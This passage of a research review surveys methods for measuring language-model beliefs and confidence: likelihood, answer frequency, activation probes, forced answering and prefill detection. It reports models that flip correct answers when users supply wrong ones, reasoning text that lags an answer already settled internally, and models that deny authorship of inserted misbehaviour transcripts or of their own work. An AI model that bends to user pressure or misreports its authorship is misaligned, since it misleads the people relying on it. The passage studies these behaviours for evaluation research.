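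For example, suppose a model begins its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time, "C" 5% and "A" 3%. When it begins with "Sure", it goes on to choose A 80% of the time and C 10%. Overall, it chooses A about 75% of the time and C about 14%. Comparing the answer letters at the first position gives C, because the comparison covers only the few replies that begin with an answer letter.

First-token probabilities were also easier to influence than written answers. One version of the prompt included a dummy question with the answer "C" to show the format. With that prompt, the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest probability on about 85% of the survey questions, compared with 32% when the prompt had only an instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

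These models are old, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. But Guo and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B shows that the cause persists. The rewrite probe can have the same problem when the model would naturally begin with a comment on the solution.

### When likely responses are correct

The results so far concern answers of a few words. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured how the probability of a longer response relates to its correctness, using models from three families on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, programming and instruction following. This probability is the forced likelihood of a whole response that the model itself wrote.

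When researchers compared responses across the questions in a dataset, more probable responses were often more likely to be correct. The link was strongest on MATH500, where the correlation was nearly perfect. However, they calculated this correlation by sorting the responses into ten groups by log-probability and correlating the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual responses, so the figure greatly overstates how well probability predicts whether a single response is correct.

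Among responses to the same question, probability and correctness had no consistent link. The researchers sampled 32 responses per question and found correlations spread evenly around zero, so the more probable response was wrong about as often as it was right. Only MATH500 had a positive average correlation.

The two results are compatible, as these invented log-probabilities show:

| Question | Response | Log-probability | Correct |
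|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −18 | No |
| Easy | 2 | −20 | Yes |
| Easy | 3 | −24 | Yes |
| Hard | 1 | −55 | No |
| Hard | 2 | −58 | No |
| Hard | 3 | −60 | Yes |

The most probable response to each question is wrong. Probability still seems to track correctness across all six responses, since two of the three most probable are correct and only one of the three least probable is. Easy questions tend to have responses that are both predictable and correct, which is enough to produce a correlation across a dataset.

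Probability was least informative for comparing responses to the same question, which is the comparison an investigator makes to find out whether a model prefers the reference to competing answers. It tended to be even less informative on questions where few of the 32 responses were correct, and these are the questions for which people would use the rewrite probe.

This result doesn't conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' findings, because their answers were only a few words long, while a worked solution is one of many ways to reach its answer.

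Zenn and Geiping found that giving more probable responses more weight in a vote often produced a worse result than a simple majority vote. The weighting should have helped if the more probable responses to a question were the better ones.

Generating more probable responses didn't reliably help either. Zenn and Geiping report in their conference abstract that *power sampling* often gave responses that were both more probable and more accurate, while methods that look for the single most probable response often lowered accuracy. Power sampling favours responses with a high overall probability but still produces a variety of them. They are more cautious in the full paper, where taking a majority vote over power samples mostly helped on MATH500 but lowered accuracy on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

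### Using a score to decide which answers to trust

Even when likelihood separates right answers from wrong ones across a dataset, the separation may be too weak to act on. Alves and Vermeersch asked how many of a model's answers a company could use without human review if those answers had to be 90%, 95% or 97% accurate. The model was the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and 81% of its answers were correct.

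| Score | AUROC | Accepted at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Model's judgement in a separate prompt | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average log-probability has a respectable AUROC, but a company that needed 95% accuracy could use it to accept only 15.4% of the answers. Such a strict target depends on the answers with the highest scores, and too many of those were wrong. The AUROC can still be respectable because it summarises the whole ranking. On six datasets that the probe was not trained on, the company could accept only 0.3% of answers at the same target using log-probability, compared with 20.7% using the probe.

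Log-probability did this well only when the researchers averaged it over the answer's tokens. Averaging over the model's whole output, which included formatting and a longer explanation, lowered the AUROC to 0.64. Averaging a rewrite likelihood over a full solution could dilute the signal in the same way.

Almost all the questions came from SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. The model was therefore mostly choosing words to copy, and the likelihood of those words still gave some indication of whether they were correct. This is mildly encouraging for the rewrite probe, although in the probe the investigator, not the model, chooses the words to be copied.

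Alves and Vermeersch left out sampling methods because of the computation they require, so their results can't show whether answer frequency would have done better. The experiment with stored competition solutions is more relevant here, because in it a fresh solution did better than the average log-probability.

### What a majority shows

Answer frequency needs testing as strictly as likelihood. With enough samples, the most frequent answer is almost always the model's most probable one, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model answers the pens question with 79 in 50% of samples, with the correct answer, 69, in 40%, and with something else in 10%. The correct answer wins a vote among ten samples about 37% of the time, among a hundred about 14% of the time, and among a thousand almost never.

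*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's most common answer is wrong. Qwen3-4B attempted each of 29,434 mathematics problems eight times, without a long reasoning trace. The researchers classed the model as unsure of the 9,218 problems on which no more than six attempts agreed. In 28% of these, no answer appeared in at least half of the attempts. In the other 72%, the most common answer was correct only 69% of the time. In one example, six of the eight attempts made the same mistake.

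Across all the problems, when at least half of the attempts agreed, the majority answer was correct 87% of the time. Together, these figures imply that when seven or eight attempts agreed, the shared answer was correct about 93% of the time. There were still more than a thousand problems on which the model gave the same answer almost every time and it didn't match the reference, although a few of those references may be wrong.

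When most of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, voting fails to find the correct one, but the samples can still measure the model's belief, since a model can believe something false. If a model answers 79 in nearly every sample, the count correctly shows a stable tendency to answer 79, but that agreement isn't evidence that 79 is right.

Disagreement can also mislead, because a language model that is reliable at every step can still give scattered final answers. Chen and colleagues describe a simplified model of a problem with $k$ steps, where the chance of getting any one step right is at most $\bar{p}$ and two attempts agree only if they agree at every step. The chance of agreement is then at most $\bar{p}^{\,k}$. If a language model gets each of twenty steps right 90% of the time, two attempts will agree at most about 12% of the time. The simplified model leaves out systematic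 errors, which can lead most attempts to the same wrong answer.

The experiment supports the idea that a model can have more stable abilities than its scattered answers suggest. Qwen3-4B wrote easier problems related to the ones it was unsure of, and its average agreement was 77% on the easier problems, compared with 54% on the originals. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had selected the originals for low agreement. To find out which step of the pens question causes the disagreement, an investigator could ask for 7 × 12 and 84 − 15 separately.

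Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a model gives a particular answer in four of eight attempts, the answer's true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

Temperature can change how often sampled answers agree while barely affecting their accuracy. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle, Torrielli and colleagues took the most common of twenty sampled answers and used its frequency as a confidence score. At a temperature of 0.3, this score differed from accuracy by 61 percentage points on average. At 1.75, the difference was 4 points, while accuracy fell only from 21.8% to 20.2%. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across oracles. The researchers could choose a suitable temperature using five secret words whose answers they knew, but someone studying a single question has no such answers to tune it with. A frequency therefore means little unless the investigator reports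 the temperature.

The prompt also affects the answers. Wang and colleagues presented each survey question ten times with the options in different orders. For five of the six models, written answers changed less than first-token choices did, but they still changed. When the researchers replaced the "C" in their dummy example with "A/B/C", the written answers of the largest Llama 2 model also shifted towards A and B. Sampling a thousand replies to one version of a prompt wouldn't reveal this, because the same prompt would influence every reply. Dividing the samples among several versions is better.

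### Reading likelihood and frequency together

The table below combines the likelihood of a reference solution with how often the model reaches the same final answer when given only the question. The likelihood is high if, after length normalisation, it is close to the likelihood the model assigns to its own solutions. The frequency is high if most samples end in the reference answer. The meaning of each combination depends on whether the reference was already in the model's context when the program scored it.

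| Likelihood of the reference | Frequency of its answer | If the prompt held only the question | If the prompt also held the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model tends to give this answer, and the reference resembles its own way of reaching it | The model tends to give this answer, but the evidence for that comes from the samples |
| High | Low | The model can predict most of the solution but usually ends elsewhere, perhaps because of a few improbable tokens | Copying is enough to explain the score, so there is no evidence of a hidden preference |
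| Low | High | The model reaches the answer in other words or by another route | The model has trouble with copying or format, or objects to a step but not to the answer |
| Low | Low | The model rarely gives this answer, though it may still be able to tell it from wrong ones | The model may dispute the solution or may have failed to copy it, and the tokens it preferred can help show which |

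## Evidence from activations, interrupted reasoning and inserted text

When a reference solution has a high likelihood but its answer rarely appears in samples, we can't tell why from those two numbers alone. A measurement that doesn't depend on the model's choice of words could help, and an activation probe is the usual candidate. For instance, Gekhman and colleagues' probe identified correct answers that never appeared in a thousand samples.

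But researchers train activation probes on answers labelled right or wrong, which gives the probes information about the task that the model's own output never had. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's output probabilities gave the right verdict 50.4% of the time and a linear probe 71.0%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the probe led by less than one percentage point. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled answers, which gave its output a similar advantage. The fine-tuned model's output beat the original model's probe by 4.0 points on CREAK and 6.9 on science questions, and trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Much of a probe's lead may therefore come from the labelled answers it is trained on.

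Liu and colleagues also found that when the probe and the output disagreed, at least one of them was usually unsure, except on CREAK. On the science questions, a weighted average of the two raised GPT-J's accuracy from the probe's 88.6% to 90.5%, so each had some information that the other lacked. But the model may not use the information that a probe finds.

### Stopping a model partway through its reasoning

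An investigator can also interrupt a model's reasoning and make it answer at once, which requires no trained classifier. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared this *forced answering* with an activation probe and with the written reasoning. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option questions, MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

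1. The model reasons about a question and gives its final answer.
2. A program cuts the reasoning off at some point, adds the marker that ends it, and adds the opening of an answer line.
3. The program reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1.
4. A probe predicts the final answer from the activations up to the same point. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and reports which option the writer seems to have settled on, if any.

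The researchers scored all three predictions against the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were already highly accurate at the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, all three predictions were much less accurate at first and improved more gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed. A difference near zero means that the written text became informative about as fast as the probe or the forced answer did.

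| Model and questions | Probe compared with text | Forced answer compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The effect of difficulty is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS, whose values on the hard questions are still about half those on the easier ones.

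The study plots how often the probe and the forced answer agree at each position but doesn't tabulate the results. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, both methods failed to predict the eventual answer on about 40% of the questions. When the two disagreed at that point, the forced answer was right slightly more often, but for GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux the probe did better. Averaged over all positions, the DeepSeek-R1 probe was 88% accurate on MMLU-Redux and 68% on GPQA-Diamond. Some of that drop may come from training the probe only on MMLU-Redux, rather than from the difficulty of the questions.

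They also trained a probe on random labels, and it predicted the real answers only 28% of the time, about the same as guessing. They concluded that their main probe reads an answer already in the activations instead of working one out. The control doesn't establish this. A probe can't learn anything useful for new questions from random labels, so even one capable of working out the answers would have failed. The forced answers are better evidence, since they predicted the eventual answer early without any training on labels.

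Forcing a model to choose an answer is different from forcing it to reproduce the reference answer. Here, as in Phalod's multiple-choice test, the prompt lists every option, so the model's probabilities show which one it would choose, whereas the rewrite probe supplies only the reference. For a multiple-choice question, an investigator can get the reference's probability from the forced-answer distribution without telling the model which option is correct.

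Interrupting the model at several points could also help explain a wrong answer. If a model would have correctly answered 69 pens when stopped early but ends up with 79, its later reasoning led it away from the right answer. But an early reading can change even when it is confident. On one question about Python, the probe's confidence rose to about 90% for an option that fitted an older version of the language, then switched to another option after the model identified which version the question specified.

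Interrupting the reasoning can itself distort the result. In two mid-sized models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, even though the models were closer to answering. The researchers suggest that these models may have relied too heavily on whatever they were working out when they were interrupted. In the smallest model trained this way, forced answers were much less accurate than the model's probe throughout. The researchers say the abrupt end of the reasoning probably left this model continuing text it would not have produced, a problem that all teacher forcing shares to some degree.

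### Confidence signals that come apart

Different measures of confidence can also move in opposite directions during a single conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models short factual questions, sent a scripted reply to each answer, and had the model answer again. For each answer, first and second, Tran recorded the confidence the model stated in words, the answer's length-normalised likelihood, its P(True), and the output of an activation probe. Tran trained the probe only on the first answers. The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions.

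| The user's reply | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Activation probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and offers the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Asking again gave the model no new information and corrected none of its errors, but the likelihood of its answers still rose by 0.14. Tran interprets likelihood in these conversations as a measure of how fluently the model repeats itself. The rewrite probe has the same problem to a greater degree, except that the model repeats the reference instead of its own earlier answer.

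The likelihood also became less informative after the user suggested a wrong answer. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.630, and the activation probe's fell from 0.848 to 0.649. P(True) barely changed, going from 0.852 to 0.862. This comparison covers one model and one kind of reply, but it suggests that a supplied answer may affect a model's verdict less than it affects a likelihood.

Tran argues that measures that respond to different parts of a message can't all estimate one underlying confidence. This claim may be too strong, because the measures could share a signal and still have different biases. Before the user replied, three of the four measures separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Large differences between those three appeared only after the conversation contained an answer.

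The answer the user supplied mattered far more than whether the user objected. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 of the 200 questions wrong at first. When the user simply stated the correct answer, 57 of those 81 (about 70%) became right. When the user stated a wrong answer, 77 of the 119 right answers (about 65%) became wrong. Because these rates are similar, the model's acceptance of a supplied answer is weak evidence that it already had that answer.

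Tran then tried to correct the 81 errors without revealing the answers. Starting a new conversation corrected none of them, which is unsurprising because the program always picked the most probable token and would tend to repeat its answer. Sampling might have produced some of the correct answers. Supplying the correct answer in a later message fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

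The activation probe was also inconclusive. On errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.38, so it seemed to track the answer the model kept rather than the truth. On questions outside the probe's training data, the estimate rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, but for the other models the change was close to zero, negative or inconsistent. For three of those other models, between 29% and 59% of probes trained on shuffled labels matched or exceeded the original result, so the apparent pattern may come from the fitting procedure. Tran had planned to test two other hypotheses, neither of which the data supported, and treats the comparison of the four signals as exploratory.

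### How well a belief holds up

A model may hold a belief strongly when the belief is considered on its own, and still abandon it when the model considers something else. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile than its belief about Paris.

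Their measure adapts a theory from formal epistemology on which a stable belief stays probable given anything else that the believer hasn't rejected. Let $X$ be the set of statements the model believes or leaves open, and let $t$ be the threshold for belief. The *graded stability* of a believed statement $P$ is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of other statements } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of other statements in } X}.$$

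Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the model hasn't rejected four other statements about the pens problem. The probability of "Rosa has 69 pens left" is above 0.6 given any one of three of these statements, but drops to 0.3 given the fourth, "84 − 15 = 79". The stability is 3/4, or 0.75.

All of these probabilities come from an activation probe, a classifier trained to label each statement true, false or neither. The researchers estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$ by applying a probe to a sentence of the form "Given $x$, $P$". A "belief" in this study is therefore a statement that the probe labels true after the model has read it, whether or not the model would say it unprompted.

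Dies and colleagues tested twelve models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A statement's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Stability values depend on the probe and on how the researchers estimate conditional probabilities, so the same value can mean different things in different setups.

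To test whether stability predicts behaviour, they paired statements with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model for a verdict on each, and challenged the verdict three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the original verdict changed more for the less stable statements, though the measure counted increases as well as decreases. The differences were small, with medians between 0.01 and 0.03, and only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero. Stability may therefore add some information to a single probability, but it can't yet reliably predict which answers a model will abandon when challenged.

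### Whether confidence guides behaviour

Those studies relate measurements to behaviour without changing the internal state that is supposed to cause it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether measured confidence guides what a model does, one of the four tests of belief set out earlier.

Researchers gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured a model's confidence as the probability of the option it chose, adjusted to match accuracy more closely. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, which let the model abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones. Confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as question difficulty or the other factors tested did. At a confidence of about 77%,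 the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The researchers measured confidence before they added the fifth option, so that option couldn't have influenced the score.

For the causal test, they used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They took 25 questions where the model strongly favoured answering over abstaining and 25 where it favoured answering only slightly, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions with no intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

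This is strong evidence that the intervention controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing the model's confidence in its answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups of questions using the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. Adding the difference in activations between the groups could therefore make the model less inclined to pick the fifth option, abstaining, without making it more confident in any of the other four. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they count the fall in the probability of abstaining as part of that shift.

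A model's confidence can guide its behaviour without reliably indicating whether its answers are right. Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted its confidence fairly well but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. In all four models tested, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, even though it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the option probabilities did.

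This experiment concerned the model's confidence in an option it had chosen itself, so the result doesn't extend to a solution someone else supplied. For a comparable test, an investigator could record the rewrite likelihood of many reference solutions, then ask the same questions in new conversations without the solutions, giving the model an option to abstain. If high likelihoods predicted that the model would commit to the reference answer, they would give some information about what it relies on.

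### Text the model did not write

Teacher forcing presents the reference answer as the model's own words. If the model can detect that it didn't write them, its predictions may change for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish text inserted into their turn, called a *prefill*, from their own output.

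They used questions with no correct answer, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those on which a model gave the same preference across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. This text appeared in the model's reasoning, in roughly the first 25 words of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked it whether any of its previous text had been inserted.

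Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never wrongly reported one in its own text. Only four of the eight models did better than chance. The rates also depended heavily on the prompt. With the most helpful one tested, Opus 4.5 identified 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Warning models in advance that their text might have been altered increased both correct detections and false alarms.

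Whether a model recognised inserted text was largely separate from whether it followed it. When the researchers inserted the opening of an answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but still followed it in 28% of cases, and returned to its usual preference without flagging anything in 12%. When they inserted a complete earlier reply, the figures were 4% and 28%. Changing the style of inserted reasoning by having another model rephrase it made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it. It had little consistent effect on whether they followed the text, which depended mostly on whether the text agreed with their usual preference.

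Some of the models' apparent ability to detect inserted text came from formatting. In longer transcripts of software tasks, the evaluation program had added hidden tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed the results substantially. Some models were also more likely to claim successful work as theirs than failed work, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. In another test, Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of inserted transcripts that showed serious misbehaviour, but the test included no genuine transcripts of that kind, so the rate of false alarms couldn't be measured.

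Wang and colleagues replaced models' replies in ordinary conversations. When asked, Opus 4.6 could distinguish the replacements from the originals with an AUROC of 0.80, but models told only to continue almost never mentioned the replacement.

In the rewrite probe, a token's score may therefore depend partly on whether the preceding text looks like the model's own. A model that favours 79 might copy "69" with high probability, then give an unusually high probability to "Wait" as the next word. This would lower the score of the reference token after the number, so an investigator who looked only at the number's score would miss the disagreement.

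This goes well beyond what the study tested. It measured written replies about preferences, not token probabilities in reference solutions. So it can't show whether a model that would recognise inserted text when asked also predicts the next token differently because of it. The rewrite prompt also explains the unfamiliar style, since it contains the solution and asks the model to repeat it.

The formatting problem is easier to check, because an investigator can inspect the exact text passed to the model, including hidden tags and turn markers, and score the same solution with and without anything unusual. Formatting also affects activation probes. In Tran's experiments, Llama-3-8B failed to stop at the end of its turn and repeated its answer after a stray marker. Cutting off the repeated text reduced the probe's average rise on persistent errors from 0.87 to 0.33.
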